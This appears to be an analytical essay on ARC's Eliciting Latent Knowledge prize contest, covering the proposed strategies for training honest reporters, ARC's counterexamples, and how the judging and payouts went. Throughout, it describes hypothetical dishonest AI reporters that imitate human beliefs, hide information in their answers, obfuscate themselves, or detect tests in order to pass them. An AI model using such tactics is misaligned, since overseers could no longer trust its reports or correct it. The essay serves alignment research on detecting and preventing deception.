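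The reply was that a reporter could get a perfect score by imitating the best evaluator, and would then fail on anything that evaluator didn't understand. The author objected that the reporter never sees the best evaluator's labels, so it had no obvious way to learn to imitate that evaluator. But models often learn things that nobody showed them directly. The proposal depended on this, since nobody can show a reporter how to translate the predictor's concepts.

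## How did ARC break the entries, and which breaks still earned a prize?

ARC published a counterexample to every family of entries it described in its results, including the prize-winning ones. An entry's award therefore depended on whether the breaker had to add a substantial assumption about the world to the nine listed features. ARC also gave $1,000 honorable mentions to good entries that fell short of a prize.

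The Alignment Research Center (ARC) grouped about 90% of the submissions into families by the counterexamples that broke them. In the largest family, ARC broke several versions of the same idea and gave full prizes only for the last.

### From varied answers to useful answers

If a safe diamond and a hidden theft produce identical footage, the human simulator gives the same answers in both cases and the direct translator doesn't. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, such as those whose answers are hard to predict or change when the predictor's internal state changes.

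But a reporter's answers can vary for reasons unrelated to the truth. A bad reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a random seed, the number a program uses to start a series of random choices. It would work out which situations a person would consider possible given the footage, pick one at random using the odds that person would assign, and answer as if it were real. In the training episodes people are confident about what happened, so the choice nearly always agrees with their labels.

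Suppose, with invented numbers, that some footage leaves people 70% sure the diamond is there, and that it is there in 90% of episodes with such footage. If the reward is the unpredictability of the answer in bits, the random reporter gets about 0.88 per answer and the honest one about 0.47. The random reporter is also simpler and faster whenever human simulation is much simpler and faster than translation. ARC said it had already listed this counterexample, so the best of these entries got honorable mentions.

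Random answers aren't much use, so it might be better to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI. An entrant could train this second AI on some task and let it consult the reporter. In the most common version, the second AI had to guess the predictor's activations, the numbers inside its network as it runs. Other versions had it forecast later observations, or attack or defend the sensors.

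The random reporter may do badly at this if the second AI has limited computing power. The reporter's answers depend on the predictor's activations, but the relationship is so scrambled that working backwards from the answers could take too much computation. By contrast, an honest answer that the diamond has gone is informative straight away.

An answer can carry information that isn't part of its meaning. The same statement can be phrased in many ways, and the choice of phrasing could convey information about the predictor to the second AI but not to people. The reporter could also give arbitrary answers to questions that people can't settle, and these dishonest answers could be more useful to the second AI than honest ones. Arbitrary answers to twenty yes-or-no questions could carry up to twenty bits. Honest answers would carry that much only if each were an independent coin toss, which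 facts about a room rarely are.

ARC believed that these ways of passing information are "essentially always available". A breaker who points them out isn't assuming anything substantial about the world, so entries that failed this way also got only honorable mentions.

### The version that won

The winning entries tried to close these gaps. Many limited how much information an answer's phrasing could carry, either by reducing each answer to its meaning or by asking only questions with a few possible answers. Many also checked answers to related questions against each other, so that a reporter couldn't make up each one separately. If it answers that a thief came through the roof, its answers about the roof, the alarm and the thief's route all have to agree.

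A bad reporter now has to produce a whole story that people would find believable, and to choose the story so that the choice itself carries information. This might take too much computation to be practical. ARC claimed only that it could be feasible in some cases.

In the simplest case, people ask about something unrelated to everything else, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, and the reporter can give any answer without contradicting itself. A builder can deal with this by leaving out irrelevant questions. But if people think somebody might have tampered with the vault, the footage leaves many relevant facts open too, including whether there was any tampering. A bad reporter could fill in these facts in whatever way passes on the most information.

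This break may fail if every fact that people ask about tightly constrains the others. It may then be very hard to find a consistent story that also carries the right information, and answering honestly may be the easier way to help the second AI. The breaker therefore has to assume that enough facts constrain each other only loosely. ARC called this "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world" and awarded prizes. Its list for this family names sixteen people or teams. One of them, Holden Karnofsky, couldn't receive a prize because he was on ARC's board, but ARC said it would otherwise have awarded $15,000 for his first-round proposals.

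A participant commenting on the Alignment Research Center's results suggested a further repair. Several separately trained reporters would probably hide information in different ways, so an algorithm might remove whatever they didn't have in common, for instance by making one model work from notes written by another. The participant worried that the models would eventually learn to hide it in the same way.

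### One winning entry in detail

Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar won a prize in this family (Kumar had already received a retroactive prize). In ARC's usual design, the reporter reads the predictor's internal state, but the predictor doesn't need the reporter. *ELK contest submission* proposes putting the reporter between the observations and the prediction. One part of the network takes in the observations, builds a model of the world and answers questions. Another part has to forecast the video, and can learn about the situation only by asking the first part questions.

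Suppose the fake screen rips after an hour, and only the model can tell from the early footage that it will. A direct translator would report a weak screen, so the forecast would show it ripping. A human simulator would report only what a person would have concluded, so the forecast would be wrong. Training should therefore push the reporter towards honesty, as long as it includes episodes where a good forecast requires better-than-human understanding. Nobody has to label these episodes, since the later footage shows whether the forecast was right.

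Three kinds of training happen at once. The whole network learns from its errors in forecasting the video. The forecasting part also uses reinforcement learning, because it has to choose which questions to ask. The reporter trains on questions that people have answered, to keep its answers in ordinary language.

Krakovna, Varma and Kumar give counterexamples to their own proposal. The reporter might encode information in its answers that people can't understand. Or the forecasting part might just query the reporter for the input and forecast from that, which would leave the reporter free to be a human simulator. They suggest penalising long or unpredictable answers, and training another network to recognise questions and answers that don't look human so that training can penalise those too.

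A reader doubted that the problem of hidden information had such a simple solution. The reply was that penalizing unpredictability handles information hidden in arbitrary variation in the answers, assuming that such variation makes them less predictable than the truth. It doesn't handle the harder case, where the information is hidden in the choice of a consistent story. So the entry overcame the counterexample that would have limited it to an honorable mention, but failed against the one that ARC counted as new.

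The entry may also be uncompetitive, because a network that can forecast only through human concepts may forecast worse than an unrestricted one. Krakovna and her colleagues accept this, but reply that the loss in accuracy may be small if a high-level summary in human terms is enough for good predictions. A breaker would assume that it isn't enough. ARC assumed much the same when it rejected the comment about rewarding predictors that people could understand, so a judge who read the rule strictly could have rejected this entry on listed grounds.

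### The obfuscation dispute

Other entrants instead penalised reporters that were useful for predicting people. A human simulator has to contain a description of how people think, so another model could try to predict something else about people from the reporter's activations, such as how uncertain they would be. Training could penalise the reporter if this worked. Alternatively, an algorithm could measure how much it has to alter the reporter to make it predict human behaviour well.

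Two entries applied the same thought to a proposal in Christiano and colleagues' report, which was to penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. That penalty had failed because a reporter could check which predictor it was attached to and produce nonsense if it was the wrong one. The two entries proposed also penalising any reporter that could easily be turned into one that works with many predictors.

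ARC's counterexample to all of these is an obfuscated human simulator. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still gives the same outputs but nobody can easily understand or reuse its parts. If undoing the obfuscation is harder than learning to predict people from scratch, having the simulator doesn't help anyone predict people, and the penalty no longer distinguishes the simulator from a direct translator. ARC gave the extreme example of indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that makes it infeasible to tell which of two equivalent programs was obfuscated. It added that simpler forms would be enough to defeat the actual proposals.

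A participant objected that this kind of obfuscation takes far too much computation. ARC had argued that if human simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, then obfuscated human simulation is too, but the participant didn't think this followed. The participant quoted an estimate that obfuscating a circuit for multiplying two-bit numbers would take about 10²⁷ years on an ordinary processor, and that running the obfuscated circuit once would take over a hundred million years.

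ARC replied that obfuscation, if it is possible at all, multiplies the running time by a constant that depends only on the level of security. Translation can take arbitrarily many times longer than human simulation, so a constant slowdown can't always close the gap. Suppose human simulation takes a million steps and obfuscation makes it a billion times slower, for a total of 10¹⁵ steps. The breaker can choose a predictor so large that translation takes 10¹⁸ steps, and the obfuscated simulator is still a thousand times faster.

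The claim about a constant overstates what the known methods achieve. Some constructions produce programs only about twice as long as the original, plus an amount that depends on the size of the input. But in *Quasilinear Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs of Equivalence*, Shi, Ma and Dai describe provably secure obfuscation as having a polynomial blowup, so the overhead can grow with the program's size.

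The proposals still fail, though. The size of the human simulator depends on the people it imitates and not on the predictor, so obfuscating it takes a fixed amount of resources, however absurdly large. The listed features let the breaker make translation take more than any fixed amount, so ARC was right under the contest's rules and didn't need the constant.

The participant conceded that the counterexample was sufficient for a worst-case contest, but still expected interpretation to work in practice. They argued that although people find neural networks hard to read, each part of a network has to process what the other parts produce, so another network could presumably learn to do the same. ARC agreed that gradient descent could learn to use an obfuscated reporter's activations. But the proposals also require that undoing the obfuscation be simpler than going from a human simulator to a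 direct translator, and nobody had shown that it was.

The participant has the stronger argument about strong cryptographic obfuscation in real systems, since its overhead would far exceed any plausible gap. ARC's better argument is that weaker obfuscation might be enough. Large networks are already hard to understand, and training one to be incomprehensible could make this much worse. Neither side offered an experiment that would settle the disagreement.

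These entries got honorable mentions, and the test is less clear for them than for hidden phrasing. ARC could say that obfuscation changes only the bad reporter, not the world, since the break uses only the listed gap between simulation and translation. An entrant could answer that assuming obfuscation is easy enough is pessimistic, and that this assumption is no more obvious than some that earned other people prizes.

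### Continuity

Sam Marks proposed penalizing reporters whose answers change abruptly. The Alignment Research Center awarded Marks $20,000, the largest prize of the first round.

Suppose a robber puts up a screen that shows the camera a film of the diamond, and steals the diamond behind it. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, and half as long on each attempt after that. By the tenth attempt it takes about two thousandths of a second, and we can suppose this is the first time it goes up between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth attempts are nearly the same event, and a direct translator gives nearly the same answers about them. The human simulator answers that the diamond is gone in each of the first nine attempts but still there in the tenth.

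The footage may be a continuous function of the world, meaning that small changes in the world make small changes in the footage. A human simulator works backwards from the footage to the world, and the inverse of a continuous function can be discontinuous. Developers could search for pairs of episodes in which the predictor's activations are close together and penalise the reporter if its answers are far apart. The questions could be about things people expect to change smoothly, such as the positions of objects.

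This approach works only if nearby activations represent similar worlds. In ARC's counterexample, the predictor describes the world in sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a long list of sentences but may greatly change the world they describe, so the direct translator becomes the reporter whose answers change abruptly.

The builder could require the predictor to use a smoother representation, for example one from which the observations follow continuously. It isn't clear that such a representation always exists. Whatever the builder might use to enforce smoothness can also change abruptly. For instance, a very slightly harder push can decide whether a ball rolling up a hill goes over the top or rolls back, so its position a few seconds later jumps. ARC hadn't found a definition of continuity that avoided these problems.

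The listed features allowed the predictor to be large, strange and slow to translate, but the breaker had to add that its neighbouring states could describe very different worlds.

### Reading fewer activations

Bryan Chen, Jacob Hilton, Kevin Wang, Maria Shakhova and Thane Ruthenis won prizes for entries that restricted which of the predictor's activations a reporter could use. ARC also listed Karnofsky for this family of entries. A human simulator needs to know the observations, while a direct translator needs some of the intermediate results the predictor used to work them out. Some entries penalised the number of activations the reporter read. Others trained a second model, a reconstructor, to predict the observations from the same activations, and penalised the reporter if the reconstructor succeeded.

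A reporter that selects which activations to read as it runs may need only a few to predict what people will believe, but many more to determine what is true. The training objective then favours stopping early and answering with the belief. Christiano and colleagues had published nearly the same counterexample to penalising reporters that read the later variables, in which a model could work out the belief before the truth.

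The Alignment Research Center wrote that these were "not technically the same counterexample", though their structure was identical, and that it was a bit ambiguous whether such an entry should win. The two assumptions are logically separate, since a predictor could compute the facts about human belief late and still store them in very few places. But someone who already accepts that belief can be computed sooner than truth will easily accept that it can also take fewer activations. If a new counterexample must add a substantive assumption, this one looks like a repeat. ARC mostly avoided the decision, because most of the entries had other ingredients that needed a more complicated counterexample.

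One such ingredient fixed in advance which activations the reporter could read for each question. In the Game of Life, these might be the cells around a particular spot at a particular time. The breaker supposes that the predictor keeps a list of claims in some internal language, and that a claim's position on the list depends on what else the predictor recorded and in what order. An honest reporter limited to one position would usually find something irrelevant there. The builder then has to let the reporter search, which brings back the earlier problem.

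Another idea was to give many reporters different random selections of activations, hoping that some selections would allow translation but not human simulation. Suppose that translation needs a million particular activations and simulation needs ten. If each reporter loses one activation in a million at random, about 37% of reporters keep all the activations they need for translation, but only about one in 100,000 of those is missing any needed for simulation. Removing more activations would make translation practically impossible long before it made simulation difficult. The breaker can make the difference between the two numbers as large as necessary, so that practically every selection that allows translation also allows simulation.

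### Compressing the predictor's state

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and an anonymous entrant called "P", had another model compress the predictor's state into a shorter summary, which the reporter would see instead. The summary has to be enough to answer a large set of questions, but training also keeps it as small as possible or penalises it if a reconstructor can recover the observations from it. If the reporter can't recover what people saw, it would have trouble inferring what they believe, so answering honestly might be its best option.

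ARC's counterexample moves the human simulation into the compressor. A good compression scheme gives short codes to likely things and long codes to unlikely ones. The compressor could work out how likely each possible set of answers would seem to a person, and assign the codes accordingly. The resulting summary contains only the answers to the questions, including all the human simulator's mistakes. It is also shorter than any summary that would help a direct translator, because it leaves out everything in the predictor that has no meaning for people.

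ARC wasn't sure this could be done. The obvious method goes through every possible world, and three hundred yes-or-no questions have more than 10⁹⁰ possible sets of answers. In some settings, tricks make it need little computation, but assuming they work here is a further pessimistic assumption. ARC also thought the proposal made a bad reporter's job harder, and expected that in practice the best compressor would use something like direct translation in some places and something more like human imitation in others.

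The doubt about feasibility didn't save the proposal as a solution to ELK, because the burden of proof was on the builder. But it made the assumption a substantial one, which helped the entries win.

### Changing the predictor's mind

Abram Demski's entry tests whether a reporter's answers have the right causes. A person asks the reporter about an episode, then asks a hypothetical question, such as what would have happened if the diamond had not been in the room. An algorithm looks for the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter answer "no" when asked whether the diamond is there. It then reruns the later parts of the predictor's computation with that change. The reporter answers more questions about the result, and the person judges whether those answers are plausible.

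A direct translator gets its answer from a fairly early stage of the computation. If the algorithm removes the diamond there and reruns the predictor, an alarm might go off and the pedestal might appear empty on camera. A human simulator gets its answer from the footage at the end. Changing the footage doesn't set off any alarm in the predictor's model of the world, so the later answers may be inconsistent.

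Defining an intervention is easiest if the reporter always uses the same few variables to answer a given question, since the algorithm can then change those variables. A predictor that stores its claims in unpredictable places removes this advantage. ARC considered several ways to define an intervention in that case and didn't think any of them worked.

Suppose, for example, that the algorithm looks for the change that affects the fewest activations. A bad reporter could monitor one part of the predictor and act as a human simulator as long as that part looked normal. If the part had changed, the reporter would treat the change as a description of the hypothetical question and answer as a person would about that hypothetical. The smallest change that produces the requested answer is then a change to this one part, so the algorithm selects it. The reporter's answers are consistent, and it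 passes the test without ever reporting what the predictor represents as true.

ARC didn't explain separately why this counted as new. Unpredictable storage is probably the new assumption about the world, while the reporter that checks for changes is a new application of "get what you train for". If that application alone had been enough for a prize, it would be hard to explain why the obfuscated simulator didn't earn one.

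### Training a sequence of reporters

Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and the team of Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas proposed training a series of predictors, each slightly more powerful than the one before, with a reporter for each. They would penalize the difference between each reporter and the next instead of the total complexity of the final reporter. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because this takes only small updates.

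In the invented example for the complexity penalty, the human simulator took 1,000 bits and the direct translator took 10,000, so the penalty favored the wrong one. Suppose instead that training reaches the same predictor in 200 steps, and that each step adds 50 bits to the translator. The first predictor is so simple that direct translation is the simplest way to answer questions. At every later step, updating the direct translator takes 50 bits and replacing it with a human simulator takes about 1,000, so the penalty never favors switching.

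ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a completely different way of predicting. In the Game of Life, it might begin by tracking individual cells and later start to track gliders, the cell patterns that move diagonally, without any intermediate stage. The predictor itself can change smoothly, for instance by averaging the two forecasts and giving the new one very little weight at first. But the honest reporter needs a new translator for the new method as soon as it appears. If that translator takes 5,000 bits to specify and a human simulator takes only 1,000, adding the simulator requires fewer bits. The result is a mixed reporter, which might be honest about whatever the predictor represents in the old way and dishonest about the rest.

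The builder can reply that a predictor with two methods would benefit from translating between them. It could simulate most of the grid with gliders and switch to cells where the detail matters, and the reporter could use the same translation. ARC answered that the breaker can also assume that the predictor gains more by using those bits to improve its new method. None of this was on the list, which described a finished predictor and not how it had developed.

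A participant proposed a variation in which each reporter translates from one predictor to the slightly weaker one before it, and only the weakest is translated for people. Imitating a predictor almost as complicated as the one being translated saves very little, so simulation would offer less advantage. The participant also recognized that if a small increase in size suddenly made one predictor much more complicated than the last, imitating the weaker one could become the simpler option at that step.

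### Using people's concepts as a tool

ARC described one more prize-winning strategy but listed no one's name for it. The predictor would run for a while, and the reporter would translate its state into human terms. Another AI would then reason about that description as a person would, perhaps much better, and the reporter would translate the conclusions back for the predictor to use. An honest reporter might save the predictor some work this way, but a human simulator gains nothing from the help because it has to do all the human reasoning itself just to produce the description.

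The counterexample is that the reporter has more efficient ways to use a helper than telling it the truth. The reporter could describe an imaginary room with a computer in the corner, running whatever calculation the predictor needs, and make everything in the story depend on the computer's output. The helper would then spend its time on the calculation. This might be close to the best use of the helper, but the description would have almost nothing to do with the vault.

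### Entries outside these families

ARC also replied to several kinds of proposal without saying whether they had earned a prize. One was to train on the judgments of more and more careful evaluators. This has the same problem as the comment about a hundred evaluators, except that the reporter might imitate an evaluator slightly more careful than any in the training data. Numbering the evaluators and asking for the judgment of one with a very high number doesn't solve this. A model that has learned how people produced the data might treat a number nobody could have reached as a sign that something had gone wrong.

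Training the reporter in simulated worlds, where the programmer knows the truth, works only if the simulations are realistic enough that the reporter stays honest outside them. Nobody could build such simulations by hand. A learned simulator could be realistic enough, but finding out what is true in its simulated worlds would require solving ELK, the original problem.

When training rewards answers that help a person forecast the video, a human simulator can predict the whole video and then give the answers a person would give after watching it. Surprisingly, these answers may help people more than the truth does, because people will forecast from them assuming that the world works as they expect.

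Some entrants wanted to train many reporters and keep those that agreed with each other. This helps only if some of them are already direct translators, and if training favours human simulators, selecting for agreement will too. Others wanted to hide random parts of the input to make it harder to work out what a person would think. ARC's counterexample was a bad reporter that guesses the missing parts as well as it can, given that the person was confident enough to provide a label.

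Most of these proposals change the data or reward certain answers without looking at how the reporter arrives at them. Friedl later proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect during training. This agrees with ARC's suspicion that a solution would have to use the model's internal structure. The theorem doesn't rule out a behavioural strategy that works most of the time, but such a strategy wouldn't have met ARC's worst-case standard.

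The table lists the main families with the assumption that decided each award.

| Strategy | What the breaker relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward varied answers | A reporter that picks believable situations at random, which ARC said it had already listed | Honorable mention |
| Reward answers that help a second AI | Information in phrasing or in arbitrary answers, which ARC thought always available | Honorable mention |
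| The same, with limits on phrasing and consistency checks | Enough loose facts to carry information in a consistent story | Prize |
| Penalise reporters that help to predict people | An obfuscated human simulator that is still cheaper than translation | Honorable mention |
| Require continuous answers | Similar internal states that stand for very different worlds | Prize |
| Limit the activations a reporter reads | Beliefs that take fewer activations to work out than the truth, or facts with no fixed location | Prize, with some ambiguity about what was new |
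| Compress the predictor's state | A cheap way to approximate the best code for human beliefs | Prize |
| Use the reporter to define interventions | Facts with no fixed location, and a reporter that detects the intervention | Prize |
| Train a sequence of reporters | Separate methods of prediction with nothing useful in between | Prize |
| Use human reasoning as a tool | A dishonest description that gets more useful work out of the helper | Prize category, with no winner named |

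## How did the judging hold up with 197 entries?

ARC managed to judge 197 entries, largely because many used the same few ideas. Its decisions on individual entries were less dependable. ARC admitted to mistakes it had no time to correct, and it spent most of one public discussion criticising the wrong submission.

### What ARC paid

The Alignment Research Center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. About 16% of the entries won a prize, and 28% earned some money. The prizes totaled $250,000, or about $7,800 each.

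Nobody won the $50,000 prize, which ARC had offered for an idea it hadn't considered. The quality of the entries surprised ARC, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But at a high level, most entries explored approaches that ARC had also considered.

Most of the prizes were probably small. Every award in the first round was a multiple of $5,000, and if the later ones were too, at least half of the 32 prizes were for the minimum amount. (The prizes cost $90,000 more than 32 minimum prizes would have, which is eighteen steps of $5,000. Sam Marks's $20,000 accounts for three steps, so at most fifteen other prizes can have been above the minimum.)

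The first round covered entries that arrived before January 14. The Alignment Research Center evaluated 30 distinct proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000. Apart from Marks, the winners were Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Scott Viteri, Jacob Hilton and the anonymous "P", with $10,000 each, and Maria Shakhova, with $5,000. Hilton and Holly Mandel shared another $5,000. ARC counted eight winners but named only seven people, so it may have counted Hilton twice.

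If each first-round award counts as one prize, subtracting these figures from the final ones gives a rough estimate for the rest of the contest.

| | First round | Later entries | Whole contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 30 | 167 | 197 |
| Prizes | 7 | 25 | 32 |
| Share that won a prize | 23% | 15% | 16% |
| Prize money | $70,000 | $180,000 | $250,000 |
| Mean prize | $10,000 | $7,200 | $7,800 |

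ARC said that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, but did not say when they were stricter. Later entries won less often, but the numbers are too small to show that ARC became stricter. At the later rate, the 30 early entries would have produced four or five winners instead of seven, and a difference of that size could easily be luck. The early entrants may also have been better prepared.

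The total may include some of the four retroactive prizes, which together came to $11,000. The $3,000 and $2,000 awards can't be part of it, because they are too small to be among the 32 prizes and too large to be honorable mentions, but the $5,000 and $1,000 awards could be. It seems more likely that ARC left out all four, in which case it paid $285,000 altogether.

### How ARC got through the entries

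The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had encouraged people to enter even if they doubted their qualifications. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, ARC worried that good potential hires were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. ARC warned in its contest announcement that it might not have time to respond to every submission if it got more than it expected.

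ARC's announcements don't give the number of hours it spent judging. At one hour per entry, 197 entries would have taken one person about five working weeks, or each of ARC's two researchers about two and a half. Entrants could easily spend much longer on a single entry. Holden Karnofsky estimated he spent 20 to 30 hours on his proposals, including time to understand the problem.

The rules also shifted some of the judges' work to entrants. Entrants submitted their proposals in a standard Google Doc template and allowed ARC to add comments if it had questions. They had the list of nine features, so they could explain how their strategy dealt with each one.

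Viteri, in *Abstraction, Agents, and ELK*, did exactly this. The proposal is to learn a translation *F* from the machine's states of knowledge to a human's. Starting from any machine state, there are two routes to a prediction in human terms. The machine can predict what happens next and *F* can translate the result, or *F* can translate the starting state and the human's model can make the prediction. If *F* is a good translation, the two routes should end in nearly the same place. Training therefore minimises

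distance(*h*₁, *h*₂) + λ × |*U*(*h*₁) − *U*(*h*₂)|

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the human states at the ends of the two routes, and *U* measures how much the human would like each one. The second term makes errors more costly when they affect something people care about.

Viteri then copies out the nine features and answers them one at a time, which makes the weakest answers easy to find. One feature is that the correct translation may be extremely complex, a problem Viteri leaves to future machine learning algorithms. Another is that there may be no later action that reveals the tampering. Viteri expects the human's state of knowledge to differ enough in such a case for *F* to recognise it, but adds, "I am unsure about this."

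The entry also addresses some objections that weren't on ARC's list. One is that *F* could translate every machine state into a single human state that never changes, such as the belief that the universe has reached its heat death. Both routes would then end in the same state, and the loss would be zero. Viteri replies that a person who believed this and then saw a sun would change their mind, so that state isn't fixed.

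ARC could use the list to decide where to look, but it still had to judge whether the answers were good enough. Viteri gives an example in which the human and the machine each have only two states, "diamond" and "no diamond". The structure of the two models may then not distinguish the correct translation from one that swaps the two answers. The entry assumes that realistic models have too many connections between states for such exact ties. A judge has to decide whether a breaker may assume otherwise, and whether that would be a new assumption.

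ARC also helped improve this entry. Viteri writes in an opening note that it is mostly a copy of an earlier submission, with changes Mark Xu requested by email. This help probably made the entry easier to judge fairly, but it took time, and ARC couldn't do the same for everyone.

ARC meant most of its feedback on rough outlines to be much shorter. It planned three standard replies between a clear yes and a clear no: the idea might qualify if the entrant made it clearer and dealt with a particular problem, it was unlikely to qualify, or ARC couldn't easily understand it. These replies could save entrants and ARC from spending time on a full proposal that would fail.

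A short reply can also leave an entrant not knowing what went wrong. One person with no background in AI safety submitted an analysis that reduced the vault to a few true-or-false values. ARC sent brief comments on the entrant's remarks about reading the report, but didn't mention the analysis itself or answer a follow-up message. The entrant later asked in public whether the work had been "Not Even Wrong", meaning too confused to be worth correcting. Another person compared this to the way some rejected job applicants decide they must be terrible candidates. The entrant accepted that ARC had handled a great many submissions, so its silence was at best weak evidence that the work was that bad. That is fair, but the contest was meant to help people understand the problem, and this entrant learned where the analysis had gone wrong only from another reader.

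### Why similar entries saved work

Overlap among the proposals saved the most work in judging. When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the results, it wrote that it had "underestimated how much convergence there would be." It described about sixteen kinds of strategy, which covered roughly 90% of the submissions, or about 177 entries, an average of eleven for each kind.

Once ARC found a counterexample to one version of a strategy, it could try the same counterexample on the others. Sometimes it didn't have to write a new one. For example, many entrants suggested using AI assistants to help people label the data, an approach Christiano and colleagues had already discussed in their original report. If the 197 entries had all been unrelated, ARC might have needed a separate counterexample for each.

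The winning entries were similar too. ARC's list of winners by family has 29 listings, counting each team once, and 16 of them are for training a reporter that is useful to another AI. This may be partly because all the entrants started from the same report, with the same examples of strategies and counterexamples. A contest on a less carefully defined problem might get fewer similar entries, which would give its judges more work.

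The list of winners is incomplete, however. ARC awarded 32 prizes, but the list has only 27 listings, excluding two for Karnofsky, who couldn't receive a prize. Viteri and Mandel, who both won money in the first round, are missing. Their work may be among the 10% of submissions that ARC didn't describe, but either way, readers can't tell which counterexample ARC thought had broken it.

ARC said it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls" and had "no doubt made plenty of mistakes". It apologised for the mistakes but didn't plan to try to correct them, because it didn't have time. If one of these judgment calls went against an entrant, they got $1,000 instead of at least $5,000 and had no formal way to appeal.

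### The case of P

Entrants could still object in the comments on the results. P objected over their fifth proposal, which had received only an honorable mention. P had already won $10,000 in the first round and was listed as a winner for a different proposal, which was to compress the predictor's state.

Most reporters take the predictor's activations and produce an answer. P wanted to train a model to do the reverse, by taking a question and an answer and generating the activations that would go with them. To answer a new question, the system would try every possible answer and choose the one that best explained the activations it actually saw. By Bayes' rule,

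P(answer | question, activations) ∝ P(answer | question) × P(activations | question, answer)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "yes" is nine times as likely as "no" before the system uses the activations, but that these activations are 1,000 times as probable if the answer is "no" as if it is "yes". The odds are then about 111 to 1 in favour of "no".

P thought that a penalty on computation would make this system honest. Given the answer "a diamond is on the pedestal", an honest model can directly generate the activations that represent a diamond. A model based on human beliefs needs more computation, because it must consider every situation in which a person would give that answer, including one where a screen hides an empty pedestal. People are always right in the training data, so the extra computation wouldn't improve the model's predictions.

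The discussion went as follows:

1. P assumed that ARC had rejected the proposal because a reporter could give random answers, and argued that this counterexample didn't apply.
2. ARC replied that it had put the proposal in a different family, the one for reporters that are useful to another AI. It thought it had left P's name off that list because P had won a prize for something else, and said it had been inconsistent about listing people more than once.
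3. P answered that the counterexample to that family didn't apply either. In that family, a reporter earns a reward for informative answers, so it benefits from hiding extra information in them. P's model would be trained to match the real distribution of activations, and hiding information would only increase its loss.
4. ARC looked at the document again and said it had misremembered the proposal. It offered a new counterexample, in which the model generates what a person would imagine and fills in the remaining activations at random.
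5. P pointed out that the model had to predict those activations, so random ones would give it a terrible loss.
6. ARC asked how the model would represent probabilities, and discussed a version that generates the activations one after another. P replied that this was probably the worst possible choice, and that the first page of the document had specified a variational autoencoder, a kind of network that can generate all of them together.
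7. ARC then realised that it had been reading P's second submission throughout the discussion and hadn't noticed that the fifth was very similar.

ARC now agreed that the idea seemed more promising than the versions it could defeat with hidden information, but it sketched another counterexample. Suppose the model does generate the predictor's state in order, and the state records tampering with the camera before it records what happened to the diamond. The model has learned from episodes in which people were right, so at first it treats the answer it was given as correct. When it reaches the tampering, it treats the person as probably fooled and stops relying on the answer. A hidden theft then fits the answer "yes" quite well, since a fooled person would say "yes", and the system may choose it.

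ARC thought something like this would work, but said its sketch was "not yet a formal description" and that it would think about it more. P replied that the model would gain nothing in size or accuracy by behaving this way, and asked for pseudocode. P later withdrew this reply without giving a reason in the discussion, and ARC didn't record a final verdict there.

Someone else raised a simpler problem. The model might learn to generate both the diamond's position and its image on camera from the answer, and it is unclear what the system would do when the two disagreed. P expected it to give some weight to each. An AI trying to get the answer "yes" would then keep both the real diamond and its image in place, which P thought was acceptable. That might be true in practice, but ARC required honesty in the worst case, and a system that gives some weight to the image could still be fooled.

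The honorable mention may have been the right award even though ARC's original reason for it was wrong. ARC compared its last counterexample to the listed one against penalising reporters that read later variables. If that counterexample was enough to defeat P's proposal, the proposal didn't deserve a prize. But ARC also said that P's proposal seemed somewhat harder to break, so the breaker may have needed an additional assumption, in which case the proposal should have qualified. Settling this would require working out the counterexample in full.

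ARC didn't find the mix-up until its fourth reply. Writing four replies for each of the 165 entries that didn't win a prize would have meant 660 replies, so it's understandable that ARC didn't offer to review its decisions.

### Wrong rejections and wrong awards

P's case shows how a judge can reject an entry over a counterexample that doesn't break it. Sorting entries into families makes this more likely, because two proposals can look alike but differ in the detail that determines whether a counterexample works. P's second and fifth submissions were so similar that ARC confused them even while discussing them with P.

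A judge can also make the opposite mistake and award a prize to an entry without noticing that a listed counterexample breaks it. The entry by Krakovna and her colleagues might be an example, since a strict judge could have rejected it as uncompetitive.

Wrong rejections are easier to discover than wrong acceptances, because the entrant knows the proposal well and has a reason to complain. But ARC grouped its published counterexamples by family rather than by entry, so P had to guess which one ARC had used, and guessed wrong. A winner has much less reason to look for a mistake. Other people could have checked the winning entries, but ARC didn't publish them all and only encouraged entrants to post their own.

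One winner wrote that their $10,000 proposal survived the counterexamples ARC had published against its family of proposals, unless they had missed something. They hadn't found a convincing counterexample themselves, though they weren't sure the method was very promising in practice. If they were right, ARC's counterexamples didn't apply to this entry either, but its author still won a prize.

Neither case gives an error rate. Only a few entrants discussed their results in public, and they were probably the ones most confident that ARC had misjudged them.

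## What kinds of work did the rule reward?

Even if the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had judged every entry correctly, a prize would have shown only that an entry got past a published list of counterexamples. The easiest way to get past the list isn't always the most useful work on ELK. But ARC also wanted more people to understand the problem, and an entry could help with that without bringing a solution any closer.

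### Paying for a single move

ARC paid for a single new move, even if the strategy could still be broken. Entrants could therefore admit to a flaw in their own strategy without hurting their chances, as long as the flaw was new, and ARC offered more for proposals that came with new counterexamples. If ARC had paid only for strategies that nobody could break, entrants would have had a reason to hide the flaws they found. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar described two ways to break their own entry and still won.

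Entrants without a counterexample had to be precise, which made disputes easier to settle. For instance, P could answer one of ARC's objections by pointing to the first page of the proposal.

An entrant could also win $5,000 with an idea that ARC had already considered but hadn't published. Such an entry did little to help solve ELK, but rewarding it was a reasonable way to test possible colleagues, since they had to do much the same thinking as ARC to arrive at the idea.

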